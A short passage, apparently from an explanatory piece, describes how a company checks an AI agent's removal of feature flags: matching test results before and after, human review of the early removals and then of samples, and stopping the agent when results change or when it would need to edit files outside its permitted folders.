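The check can be narrow too. The company sets the flag to its final value, runs the repository's tests before and after the removal, and requires the same results. Because those tests may miss faults, engineers should review every removal in the first few repositories and a random sample after that. The agent should stop if a test result changes or if it needs to edit a file outside the folders it is allowed to change.
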